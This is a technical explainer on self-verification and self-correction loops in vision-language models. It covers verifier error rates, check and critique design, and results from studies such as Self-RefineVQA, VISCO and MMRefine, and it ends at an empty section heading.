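# Self-verification and self-correction loops in multimodal models: how they are built, when they stop and how they fail

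## What a verify-and-correct loop is

A verify-and-correct loop checks an AI model's answer before returning it. If the answer fails, the model corrects it and the loop checks it again, until an answer passes or the loop reaches its limit on rounds. Researchers first built these loops for text-only models. They now also use them with multimodal models, which take in or produce images as well as text, and images make answers harder to check.

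A user asks a model for a company's 2023 revenue from a scanned page of accounts with one column for 2023 and another for 2024. The model finds the right row but reads one column too far and answers with the 2024 figure. A second prompt then has the same model check the row, the column and the number where they cross against the image. The model finds its figure under the 2024 heading and rejects the answer. It rereads the table with this objection in its prompt, gives the 2023 figure, and accepts it after a second check. Gautam and Harit (2026), in *Cycle-of-Thought*, call the original error spatial drift and built a table-reading loop named Self-RefineVQA to catch it.

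The general loop fits in seven lines:

```
candidate = generate(image, question)
repeat up to cap times:
    verdict, critique = verify(image, question, candidate)
    if verdict is "accept":
        return candidate
    candidate = correct(image, question, candidate, critique)
return candidate
```

The model in the example is a *vision-language model* (VLM), which takes images and text as input and writes text. The *candidate answer*, or candidate, is the answer being checked. If the model produces images instead, the candidate is an image and the rest of the loop stays the same. The *verifier* is whatever checks the candidate. In the table example it was the same model under another prompt, but it can also be a separately trained model or an ordinary program, such as one that adds up a column. The verifier returns a *verdict* (accept or reject) and usually a *critique*, which explains what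 is wrong and is passed to the correction step. The *iteration cap* is the largest number of rounds the loop may run. The *stopping rule* determines, from the information available at run time, whether to return an answer or continue. In the example, the loop stops when the verifier accepts a candidate or the loop reaches the cap.

If the loop ends at the cap, the code returns the latest correction without checking it. A builder who wants every returned answer to be checked has to add one more check after the last correction. A more fundamental problem is that the verifier can accept a wrong answer, which also ends the loop. The code can't test for correctness directly, because nobody knows at run time whether the candidate is right.

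### Four rates

A candidate is right or wrong, and the verifier accepts or rejects it:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate is right** | The loop returns a right answer | *False rejection*: the correction step rewrites a right answer and may damage it |
| **Candidate is wrong** | *False acceptance*: the loop returns a wrong answer | The correction step gets a chance to repair the answer |

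The *false acceptance rate* is the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and the *false rejection rate* is the probability that it rejects a right one. The false acceptance rate is calculated over wrong answers only, so it can be high even when most verdicts are correct. For example, if 90 of 100 candidate answers are right and the verifier accepts all 100, then 90% of its verdicts are correct but its false acceptance rate is 100%.

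Two more rates describe the correction step. The *repair rate* is the probability that a correction turns a wrong answer into a right one, and the *damage rate* is the probability that it turns a right answer into a wrong one. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured both in text-only models, calling them recovery and harm. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, first got 230 of 1,319 school maths problems right. One round of revision repaired 381 of the 1,089 wrong answers (35.0%) and damaged 44 of the 230 right ones (19.1%). Accuracy rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, but those figures alone don't show that some right answers were lost. A model that started out mostly right would have fared worse with the same two rates, because it would have had more right answers to damage and fewer wrong ones to repair.

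Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, built a mathematical model of the loop from these four probabilities. They also combine the verifier's two error rates into a single number for its *discrimination*:

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

J is the probability of accepting a right answer minus the probability of accepting a wrong one. A perfect verifier has J = 1. A verifier that accepts everything has J = 0, and so does one that decides by coin toss, because their verdicts don't depend on whether the answer is right.

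The errors can also compound. In the paper's opening example, the first candidate is correct, but the verifier rejects it. The correction step then makes it wrong, and the verifier accepts the wrong version, so the loop reports success.

All four rates are averages. Wu, Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the same verifier may err more often on some items than on others, and that repeated checks of one item may repeat the same mistake. Rates that a builder measures on clean spreadsheets are a poor guide to the rates on crumpled invoices.

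### What the loop is not

A *majority vote* samples several independent answers to the same question and returns the most common one, without verifying or correcting any of them. *Best-of-N* samples N independent answers and returns the one a verifier prefers, but it doesn't correct that answer. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) excludes both methods from self-correction because neither refines an answer.

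A loop keeps rewriting one candidate, so each round starts from the previous round's output, including any errors it introduced. Sampling leaves every answer unchanged, so a bad verifier in best-of-N can pick a wrong answer but cannot corrupt a right one. But sampling doesn't pass a critique from one attempt to the next. If most of the samples misread the same column, the vote returns the misreading.

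Results for one method therefore don't carry over to another, even when the same model does the judging. *Aha Moment Revisited* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared voting with best-of-N on geometry questions with diagrams, using small VLMs and four samples per question. VLAA-Thinker-3B got 44.2% of the questions right with a single answer and 46.4% with a majority vote. When the model itself chose among its four answers, accuracy fell to 27.5%.

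The loop also differs from a model writing "Wait, I made a mistake" and continuing within the same response. That response contains no separate verdict for a program to act on and no rounds to limit. Wu, Li and colleagues found no measurable gain from this kind of correction in their models.

### Intrinsic self-correction and outside feedback

*Intrinsic self-correction* is correction by the same model with no outside information about whether the answer is right. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* to distinguish this case from correction with feedback from people, other models or tools. A VLM that looks at the same picture again is still correcting itself intrinsically, because the picture was part of the question. An independent reading of the cell by a text-recognition program is outside feedback, as is a second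 model's opinion.

Huang and colleagues found that intrinsic correction made text models worse at reasoning. GPT-4's score on a sample of school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. Later results are more mixed. Zhang's study tested 82 combinations of model and task across 29 open models, and a round of revision lowered accuracy in 39 of them. The "cannot" in the title of Huang's paper is therefore too strong as a general rule, but a builder who adds an intrinsic loop without measuring its effect still has close to an even chance of lowering accuracy. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that self-correction works well where reliable external feedback is available, and that the bottleneck elsewhere is producing the feedback.

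### Origins

The pattern dates from three 2023 papers, all on text. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one language model wrote an output, wrote feedback on it and rewrote it, using three prompts and no training. The loop stopped at a set round or when the feedback contained a stop signal, and ran for at most four rounds. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks, such as writing dialogue and speeding up code.

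Maths was the exception, with GPT-4 improving only from 92.9% to 93.1% and ChatGPT from 74.8% to 75.0%. Madaan and colleagues attributed this to the check, because ChatGPT's feedback amounted to "everything looks good" in 94% of instances. About a quarter of ChatGPT's first answers were wrong. If the 94% applies to those first answers, the false acceptance rate was at least 76%, even assuming that every objection was to a wrong answer.

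*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) uses an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt and a self-reflection model that writes notes on what went wrong. The actor tries again with these notes in its prompt, and the loop repeats until the evaluator judges an attempt correct. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the evaluator compared each answer with the dataset's correct answer. Using the correct answer to decide when to stop is called *oracle stopping*, and no system in real use can do it.

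*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) gave the verifier Google search for factual questions and a code interpreter for maths. It lists three stopping conditions: a critique that finds the answer satisfactory, a maximum number of rounds, and feedback from the environment. The question-answering runs also stopped if the answer stayed the same through two corrections in a row. Most of the improvement came from the tools. On HotpotQA, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 model went from 33.7% exactly correct answers to 38.7% with search, but only to 34.9% when it had to supply its own evidence.

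### What images add

The 2023 loops worked on problems whose evidence was already text. Gautam and Harit argue that table images are different because the model may have misread the image, and criticism in words alone cannot fix that error.

A *perception error* is a mistake about what the image shows, such as a misidentified object, a misjudged spatial relation or a misread symbol. A *reasoning error* is a mistake in what the model concludes from the image, such as an invalid step, a missing premise or a contradiction. *MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses these definitions and adds two categories, for misapplied background knowledge and misunderstood questions.

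Suppose the user had asked how much revenue grew between 2022 and 2023, and the model again took the 2024 figure for the 2023 one. It then subtracts and divides correctly to get a percentage, so each line follows from the one before. A verifier that rereads only this text cannot find the error, because the misread figure has to be checked against the image.

Misreading the image is a common cause of wrong answers in multimodal models. *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) traced 51.3% of the wrong answers that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open vision-language model (VLM), gave on a visual maths benchmark to this cause. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) found that perception and reasoning errors together made up roughly 90% of the mistakes it analysed. Models also have trouble telling different types of error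 apart. Shi and colleagues gave twelve VLMs chains of reasoning with exactly one planted error and told them that an error was there. The best model correctly identified the type of error in 66.65% of cases, compared with 89.52% for the stronger group of human experts.

Keeping the image in the prompt during the check, as the pseudocode does, does not ensure that the model uses it. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, placed one false sentence about the image, such as a wrong wall colour, at the start of a model's written reasoning and let the model continue. They counted only questions that the model answered correctly without interference. On photographs, ten open VLMs kept 94% of their right answers when the inserted sentence was harmless filler. When it was false, they recovered the right answer only 50% of the time, even though the picture was still available. Replacing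 the picture with a written description raised recovery to 86%. The gap was much smaller for charts and pages of mathematics, where a false value is more likely to clash with something else on the page.

*Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts* (2026) also found that models reflecting on their answers about video drew mainly on their own earlier text. In *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026), models reconsidered the image less as their reasoning went on, while they reconsidered their argument most midway through. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Modality Disconnect in Self-Reflection via Closed-Loop Visually Grounded Verification*, use the term "modality disconnect" for the problem of a model revising the wording of an answer without going back to the visual evidence.

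Those experiments concern models continuing or revising their own text. A verifier that starts from a clean prompt, with only the image, the question and the candidate answer, might do better. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six VLMs on medical images, and the verifiers accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. In a side comparison, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general benchmarks, but the paper's explanation applies to any image. Solving an equation may take many steps, while checking a solution can take one substitution, and a visual question often has no such shortcut. To check the 2023 revenue, the verifier has to find the row and column again, and a model that misread the table the first time can make the same mistake again.

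## Designing the check

A builder has to decide who judges the answer, what the judge receives, how it is prompted and what it returns to the loop. In the revenue example, the model judged its own answer against the whole page and returned a critique. The builder could instead have used a second model, a crop of the table, a single yes-or-no question or a numerical confidence.

### Who judges

The simplest judge is the model that wrote the answer, running under a second prompt. It has the same weaknesses but a narrower job. *VeriHarness* (2026), which describes a verification system for long tasks, lists ways such a judge can still gain an advantage: concentrating on one claim, looking up or recomputing evidence for it, following written checks based on earlier failures, and comparing several attempts that disagree. In a loop with one candidate and no tools, the judge can only concentrate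 on one claim and follow written checks.

The same model can also judge its answer in a fresh context, a new conversation without the exchange that produced the answer. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on text, using 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Song scored the reviews by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported errors that are real) and recall (the share of real errors that are reported). A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and a second review in the original session scored 21.7%. The single review was not significantly worse than the fresh one, so these results support a fresh context most strongly when a loop checks more than once.

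A different model may not share the generator's mistakes, and it may also be more capable. *When to Rethink* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used InternVL3 models with 2 to 38 billion parameters to judge answers from two smaller Qwen2.5-VL models to questions about photographs, school science and tables. Adding a judge improved accuracy over direct answering on all three types of question, and larger judges generally helped more.

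A second model can still be too lenient. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) tested models from more than 13 families as verifiers of AI agents that operated websites, desktop computers and robots. The verifiers tended to approve flawed work even when the agent ran on a different model, and some detected only half of the failures. This tendency grew with the gap in capability between agent and verifier, which is a reason not to use a small model to verify a much stronger one.

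A verifier's size alone is a poor guide to how well it works. *RemoteZero* (2026) trained a model to draw boxes on satellite images, using a verifier's score as the reward. The trained model placed 65.05% of its boxes correctly with a 72-billion-parameter verifier and 64.21% with an 8-billion-parameter verifier from a newer model generation.

### What the judge receives

The verifier can receive the whole image, a crop of the relevant part, or the whole image with that part marked. Marking keeps the surroundings in view. *GUI-Lens* (2026), a system for finding buttons and other controls on screenshots, draws the proposed click point on the screenshot and prompts the same model to check whether the point is on the requested control, because a plausible click can land on a neighbouring one. For the accounts page, the equivalent is a box around the chosen figure, with the year headings visible.

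A crop can give the model detail that it never received. Most systems resize an image before passing it to the model, and small print may disappear. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) tests an extreme case, using pairs of images that call for opposite verdicts but become identical after resizing. Because the model receives the same input for both images, any verifier's accuracy on such a pair is exactly 50%, and rewording the prompt or adding critiques cannot change that. A crop can help only if it is taken from the original file. On ordinary test items, however, neither sharper crops nor further reasoning beat keeping the first verdict on average, although individual items did benefit.

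The crop also has to include enough context. In a table, for example, a tight crop around one number cuts off the heading that identifies its year. *RemoteZero* measured the average probability that its verifier would answer "yes" to different views: 86.3% for a tight crop of the right place, 93.5% for the same crop with a margin, 34.9% for a box shifted off target and 11.7% for the whole image. Training worked best with a 15% margin, giving 71.29% correct boxes, compared with 65.13% without a margin and 68.17% with a 20% margin. These results come from training, so they don't show how much a margin would help in a run-time loop.

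Even an ideal crop leaves many errors uncorrected. *AdaGround* (2026) tested crops on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark for locating controls on screenshots. A crop centred on the correct target fixed only 287 of 787 failures and turned 50 right answers wrong. With another crop setting, 618 failures remained, and in 322 of them the target was inside the crop but the model chose the wrong spot. *AdaGround* therefore verifies every zoomed answer.

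The last decision is whether the judge also receives the reasoning behind the answer. The reasoning can help the judge find the faulty step, but it can also mislead it, as the false sentences in Lyu and colleagues' experiment did. In Song's text experiment, a separate reviewer that knew the context of the work scored 23.8%, no better than a fresh session. Passing only the answer is the safer default, unless the user will also receive the reasoning.

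### Yes-or-no checks on image regions

Liao, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) compared a general review with narrow yes-or-no checks in *Can Feedback Enhance Semantic Grounding in Large Vision-Language Models?*, later revised as *Can Large Vision-Language Models Correct Semantic Grounding Errors By Themselves?* (2025). The 2024 study used models from 2023, so its scores are outdated, but few studies separate the check from the correction as clearly.

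Each question pointed to a region of a photograph and asked what it showed, such as a wall or a sink. The photographs came from two collections with labelled regions: 100 images with 488 regions from ADE20k and 101 images with 628 regions from COCO. The study compared three kinds of feedback:

- **General review.** The prompt told the model to "carefully review and refine your answer". If the answer changed, the study counted that as a rejection.
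- **Yes-or-no check.** In a new conversation, the same model received only a crop of the region and a question such as whether it contained a wall. After a "no", another new conversation told the model that "wall" was incorrect and asked it to name the object again.
- **Perfect feedback.** The dataset's labels supplied the yes or no, which shows how much a flawless verifier would add.

On ADE20k, accuracy changed as follows (in %). General review ran for three rounds and the other two methods ran for five, except with GPT-4V, where all three methods ran for three.

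| Model | First answer | General review | Yes-or-no check | Perfect feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 35.9 | 28.5 | 40.3 | 53.2 |
| ViP-LLaVA | 35.9 | 25.7 | 36.5 | 53.1 |
| CogVLM | 16.0 | 9.1 | 18.6 | 22.1 |
| GPT-4V | 40.4 | 23.0 | 42.4 | 53.3 |

General review lowered accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points for the three open models and by 17 for GPT-4V. On COCO, it lowered accuracy for every model except CogVLM, which gained about one point. Yes-or-no checks raised accuracy in all eight combinations of model and dataset, by 0.6 to 4.5 points. In the 2025 version, the gains reach 8.4 points.

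CogVLM gained only about six points even from perfect feedback. A better verifier could have helped it little, because the model often failed to find the right label after being told that its first one was wrong. When given the correct label, LLaVA-1.5 reached 94.8%, but ViP-LLaVA reached only 75.0% and CogVLM 77.0%.

Liao and colleagues also scored the verdicts themselves. Replacing general review with the best yes-or-no check raised the F1 score from 51.1% to 61.7% for LLaVA-1.5, from 48.2% to 60.5% for ViP-LLaVA and from 21.9% to 40.7% for CogVLM. Crops worked best for LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM, while marks worked best for ViP-LLaVA, whose training included marked images. The choice between a crop, a mark and both together changed F1 by less than six points for each model.

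These scores and the verdict accuracies in the 2025 supplement by Liao and colleagues allow a rough estimate of J, the measure of discrimination. The estimate assumes that F1 treats right answers as the positive class, the only reading that fits CogVLM's numbers. Under general review, J was below 0.1 for all three open models, so a rewrite was almost no evidence that the first answer had been wrong. Under the best yes-or-no check, J rose to between 0.34 and 0.43, but that check still accepted about 40% to 50% of the wrong answers.

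Verdict accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, does not show this difference. For CogVLM, general review had the highest verdict accuracy of all the checks, at 59.5%, although its J was close to zero. Most of CogVLM's answers were wrong, so a check could score well just by rejecting often. Across the study's loops, verdict accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.11 with final accuracy after three rounds, compared with 0.72 for F1.

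The study cannot show which feature of the yes-or-no check helped most, because the check differed from general review in its question, its view of the image and its use of a fresh context, and it also separated judging from rewriting. The scoring was also noisy. A program matched each free-text answer to the nearest label, and 23 of the 100 matches checked by hand were wrong.

### What the prompt asks

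Yes-or-no questions have also done badly. Andrade and colleagues tried more than 28 prompt templates and found that their verifiers were more prone to approve when the prompt asked only for a verdict of success or failure. The scope of the question probably explains this. "Does this crop contain a wall?" concerns one visible thing, while "did the agent complete the task?" covers a long series of screens and requires the verifier to work out what completion means.

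In their remedy, Self-Grounded Verification, the model first receives the task and the opening screenshot, but not the agent's work, and describes what a good result would look like. It then judges the work against that description. This raised failure detection by up to 25 percentage points and accuracy by up to 14. In the revenue example, the model would identify where the 2023 figure should be before the candidate answer appears in the prompt.

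*MJ1* (2026) also puts the evidence first. Its judge, which compares two responses to a prompt, describes the images and then checks each claim in the responses against that description. This is meant to keep the verdict based on the images even after the judge has written a long explanation.

A checklist breaks a broad question into specific ones. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) prompts its verifier to check whether the image and text are enough to answer the question, whether the question has more than one reasonable reading, and whether the reasoning relies only on what the input supports. It also tells the verifier that a wrong approval is worse than abstaining.

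### A checklist for tables

Self-RefineVQA, the table-reading loop from the opening example, uses three prompts. The first contains the question and an instruction to answer it from the image. The second gives the same model the image, the question and the proposed answer. The model has to check the row alignment, the column alignment and the value where they meet, then write specific feedback. If the answer is perfect, it should write "No further changes". The third prompt contains the feedback and an instruction to review the feedback and the image before giving a refined answer. The loop ends when a program finds the stop phrase in the feedback, or after three rounds.

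Gautam and Harit tested nine models on Wikipedia tables (WikiTableQuestions), scanned documents (DocVQA) and a mixed set with many financial tables (TableVQA-Bench). Every model improved on all three. The results for two of them (accuracy in %) show the range:

| Model | WikiTableQuestions | DocVQA tables | TableVQA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 58.97 → 71.97 | 89.97 → 93.47 | 52.67 → 72.80 |
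| Qwen3-VL 8B | 72.99 → 75.90 | 93.93 → 95.02 | 82.80 → 86.73 |

The paper attributes the small gains on DocVQA to blurred and noisy scans, because a critique cannot recover text the model cannot read. But DocVQA also had fewer errors to correct. Qwen2.5-VL 3B started with about 10% wrong answers on DocVQA and 41% on WikiTableQuestions, and the loop removed about a third of the errors on each.

One experiment tested whether the critique mattered by having the model refine its answer without any feedback. Qwen2.5-VL 7B still rose from 63.48% to 68.57% on WikiTableQuestions, compared with 72.55% for the full loop. The full loop also did better with the other model and on the other datasets. Part of the gain therefore comes from answering again. The rest does not necessarily come from the content of the critique, because removing the critique also removed the verdict that lets the loop leave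 a right answer unchanged. The paper also doesn't compare the checklist with a plain request for feedback, so it doesn't show how much the row and column checks contribute.

The paper has several other weaknesses:

- The algorithm lists the correct answer among its inputs. None of the printed steps uses it, but if the actual code used it to decide when to stop, the results would depend on oracle stopping.
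- The text says the loop stops only if the critic's confidence is at least 4 out of 5. The printed prompt never asks for a confidence, and the printed algorithm only looks for the stop phrase.
- The starting scores differ between tables. Qwen2.5-VL 7B starts at 91.76% on DocVQA in the main results and at 89.48% in the ablation, yet ends at 93.31% in both. Its gain is 1.55 points in one table and 3.83 in the other.
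- The comparison with self-consistency, a majority vote over three samples, is unreliable. On DocVQA, Qwen2-VL 7B scored 96.25% with the vote and 94.46% with the loop, although the text says the loop consistently wins. A second vote score above the loop's, 87.26% on TableVQA-Bench, is identical to the same model's DocVQA score and may be a copying error. Elsewhere the vote fell about 20 points below a single answer. The paper blames samples that repeat the same mistake, but repetition alone should leave accuracy near the single-answer level.

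These problems make the size of the gains uncertain, but the prompts are still a useful starting point for builders who can measure false acceptance and false rejection rates on their own documents.

### What the judge returns

The loop needs at least a verdict that a program can read reliably. Searching free text for a stop phrase is fragile, because feedback such as "No further changes to the row, but the column is wrong" would end Self-RefineVQA's loop with a wrong answer. A separate field that can contain only "accept" or "reject" avoids this. *Knowing When Not to Answer* adds a third option, "abstain", for questions that cannot be answered from the image. Without it, the loop keeps revising its answers to those questions.

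A confidence carries more information than a verdict. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) describes how to get one from a text model, and the same method works for any VLM that exposes its token probabilities. The prompt asks whether the answer is correct and ends just before a one-word reply, True or False. The program adds up the probabilities of the different spellings of each word, such as "True" and "TRUE", and computes:

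confidence = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

If the probabilities for the spellings of True total 0.60 and those for False total 0.20, the confidence is 0.60 / 0.80, or 0.75. The builder can then set the minimum confidence the loop needs to accept an answer. This confidence is not necessarily the probability that the answer is right, and a verifier that approves too readily will give wrong answers high confidence.

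A critique helps the correction step, but writing it before the verdict may not improve the verdict. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026) trained a fact-checking verifier to write a justification first, and this verifier did worse than the paper's main one, which gave only a verdict. However, the main verifier also received another model's assessment of whether the image mattered, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the justification. Andrade and colleagues saw verifiers write reasoning that defended their own wrong approvals. These results fit a design in which the verifier notes what the image shows, gives its verdict, and explains the problem only if it rejects the answer.

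### Comparing the prompts directly

Zhu and colleagues made the most direct comparison of check prompts so far. They used Qwen2.5-VL 3B as both generator and verifier and changed only the prompt. Five prompts asked for a yes or no directly. Three others had the model write and answer one, two or three check questions of its own before its verdict. Final accuracy (in %) was:

| Check | VQA (photographs) | ScienceQA | TableVQA |
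|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.41 | 79.83 | 52.76 |
| Is the answer correct? | 47.23 | 81.71 | 55.00 |
| Does visible evidence support it? | 50.78 | 81.90 | 55.67 |
| Working back from the answer, is the evidence there? | 52.36 | 82.20 | 55.33 |
| Does it fit the question and the whole scene? | 52.11 | 81.85 | 57.00 |
| Does it contain an error? | 51.86 | 81.64 | 57.00 |
| One question written by the model | 51.72 | 81.36 | 53.66 |
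| Three questions written by the model | 50.21 | 80.58 | 51.44 |

Every direct prompt worked better than no check. The prompt that had the model judge only whether the answer was correct did worst of the five on photographs and tables, and no prompt was best on all three datasets. Accuracy fell as the model wrote more questions of its own, and when it wrote three, it did worse on tables than with no check.

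A stronger model might handle such questions better. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) had GPT-4o write and answer check questions about explanations of images. Three annotators reviewed a sample of 210 questions and judged 95.2% of the questions to be properly based on the explanation and the image, and 95.0% of the answers to be correct.

Zhu and colleagues then combined the five direct prompts in a trained system called MOTIVE, which averages the five probabilities of "yes". Its mean score with the 3B model was 63.13% over five benchmarks, compared with 60.88% for the best single prompt. Averaging the probabilities beat a majority vote over the five verdicts by only 0.4 to 0.5 points.

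The paper reports the same single-prompt scores twice, first as a test of prompts before it introduces the method and later as reduced versions of the trained system. A model trained without the verification objective also scores exactly the same as the untrained baseline on every benchmark. These matches need explaining, so differences of a point or two between prompts are weak evidence.

For the accounts page, a reasonable first version would run the same model in a fresh context, because that is easy to set up. The model would receive the whole page and a sharp crop that includes the row label and both year headings. It would locate the 2023 column before seeing the candidate answer, then answer separate yes-or-no questions about the row, the column and the value. Any "no" would reject the candidate and trigger a short critique. The evidence is strongest for replacing the open-ended review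 with specific questions. It is weaker for the fresh context and the exact crop, and none of these studies tested the whole combination. A stronger second model is worth trying if the false acceptance rate on the builder's own pages remains high.

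## Designing the correction

After a rejection, the loop calls the model again with a new prompt, which has to make a better answer likely. The builder can include only the verdict or add a critique, and can show or hide the rejected answer. The model can edit that answer or start over, and it may get a closer view of the image. In the revenue example, the new prompt could contain only the word "wrong", or also the objection that the figure appears under the 2024 heading.

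### The verdict alone or a full critique

A good critique greatly helps a model correct its answer, but models have trouble writing one. In *VISCO*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested 24 VLMs on both critique and correction. They collected 1,645 answers, each with up to five reasoning steps, from seven VLMs. The questions came from 18 datasets, ranging from maths and science to counting and reading signs, and 502 of the answers were wrong. Human annotators marked every step as right or wrong and explained each error.

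In the correction test, a model received the image, the question, the original reasoning and answer, and a critique written either by the annotators or by itself. Its *correction gain* is the percentage of wrong answers it made right minus the percentage of right answers it made wrong. These are some of the results:

| Model | Gain with human critique | Gain with own critique |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.2 | 28.8 |
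| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.7 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.0 | 24.9 |
| InternVL2 76B | 72.7 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 50.8 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 31.5 | −2.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | 33.4 | −10.2 |
| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 2.3 | −17.9 |

Two of the models could write critiques but not answer questions. All the others improved with human critiques. Their own critiques helped less, and for nine models did more harm than good. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the gap between the human-critique and self-critique columns matters more than the scores.

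Part of that gap arises because the verdict in the human critique is always right, like the perfect feedback in the experiment by Liao and colleagues. For a yes-or-no question, the word "wrong" gives away the answer. But Wu, Ding and colleagues also varied the amount of detail, and human critiques worked better when they included step-by-step labels and explanations, so the explanations helped beyond the verdict. More detail in the models' own critiques did not reliably help and sometimes hurt.

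Text-only experiments gave similar results. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026), three older models tried to correct their wrong answers to school maths problems, with and without a self-generated hint about where the error was. The hint lowered the share of wrong answers repaired from 26.8% to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and from 29.1% to 12.8% for Claude 3 Haiku. DeepSeek improved from 5 repairs out of 30 to 8, although the abstract says that hints hurt all three models. In a larger study of eight models, *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), passing on the critique nearly doubled the gain for OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, whose verdicts were the most reliable, while smaller models struggled to use it. Critiques also did not help the reasoning models in Sherlock, a study of training VLMs to correct themselves.

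A builder should therefore start with the verdict alone and add the critique only if it raises the repair rate on their own data.

### How critiques of images fail

VISCO, a benchmark by Wu, Ding and colleagues, scores a critique on whether it correctly judges the answer and each step, and correctly explains the errors. GPT-4o scored 52.4 out of 100. A human expert scored 86.5, but had access to the correct answers. Most models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did worse than random guessing at judging whether answers and steps were correct.

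Models were worse at criticising perception than reasoning, while the human expert was slightly better at criticising perception. Even on reasoning tasks, a manual review attributed 38% of the faulty critiques to perception alone and another 22% to perception and reasoning together.

They were also reluctant to reject. LLaVA-1.6 34B judged only 5.7% of its inputs incorrect, although about 30% of the answers were wrong.

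The third pattern is the opposite. Once a model had found an error, it tended to reject later steps too, even when they did not depend on it. In tests with an error planted in the middle of otherwise correct reasoning, the models marked many sound steps after it as wrong. Such a critique leads the correction step to rewrite reasoning that was already correct.

Their remedy, LookBack, makes the model return to the image before it writes a critique:

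1. The model goes through the reasoning step by step and turns each claim about the image into a question. "The toilet is directly behind the cat" becomes "Is the toilet directly behind the cat?"
2. It adds the original question to the list.
3. It answers each question from the image, without the earlier reasoning in the prompt.
4. It writes the critique with all these questions and answers in front of it.

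| Model | Critique score | Inputs judged wrong (%) | Correction gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 8B | 23.3 → 30.7 | 13.7 → 32.0 | 5.5 → 11.7 |
| InternVL2 26B | 25.2 → 38.7 | 11.1 → 31.4 | 6.0 → 14.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.0 → 55.5 | 24.2 → 33.6 | 24.9 → 36.4 |
| GPT-4o | 52.2 → 57.7 | 24.1 → 33.2 | 28.8 → 34.9 |

The improvement of "up to 13.5%" in the paper's abstract is 13.5 points of critique score. Correction gain rose by at most 11.5 points. Critiques improved more on perception tasks (13.4 points on average) than on reasoning tasks (7.1), as expected for a method that checks claims against the image. Some of the benefit may come from step 2, which is effectively a second attempt at the question, and the paper includes no test of the method without it. LookBack can also fail to preserve what a claim refers to. In one example with four images, it generated a question about "the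 blue car" without specifying which image.

### From noticing an error to fixing it

Even when a model correctly identifies an error, it often corrects it wrongly. *MMRefine* (Paik, Kim and Im, 2025) tested 17 multimodal models on 800 solutions to 200 maths problems, half of them with images. Each model had to review every solution step by step, stop at the first error, correct it and finish the solution from there. GPT-4o then judged the results against reference feedback.

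The benchmark distinguishes six outcomes. On a right solution, the model either confirms it or raises a false alarm. On a wrong solution, it can miss the error, find it, correct it, or correct it and also complete the rest of the solution properly. A complete repair also counts as an error found and corrected, so the percentages in the first three columns can only fall:

| Model | Error found | Error corrected | Solution fully repaired | False alarm on right solutions |
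|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96 | 65 | 45 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 43 | 29 | 7 |
| InternVL2.5 78B | 84 | 33 | 20 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72 | 33 | 19 | 7 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 80 | 23 | 21 | 32 |

GPT-4o corrected about half of the errors it found and fully repaired about a third of those solutions. For every model in the table, the largest drop came between finding an error and correcting it.

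One puzzle asks how much paint would cover a cube with some pieces cut out, given that the whole cube takes 9 litres. The first solution left out the inner faces. Gemini noticed the omission but miscounted the inner faces and got 8.67 litres, which it rounded to the correct option of 9. MMRefine records this as an error that the model found but did not correct, whereas a test that compares only final answers would record a successful repair.

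Paik and colleagues also sorted the first error in each wrong solution into six types: misunderstanding the problem, faulty logic, miscalculation, faulty algebra, visual perception and spatial reasoning. Gemini fully repaired 67% of solutions whose first error was a miscalculation, 35% when it was a perception error and 23% when it was a spatial one. Paik and colleagues note that some small models beat the large ones on spatial errors. Judging by the percentages, however, there were only 26 such errors, and Qwen2-VL 7B repaired nine of them to GPT-4o's three. GPT-4o's judgements also agreed with human ones only 72% of the time, which is another reason to ignore small differences between models.

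### A separately trained critic

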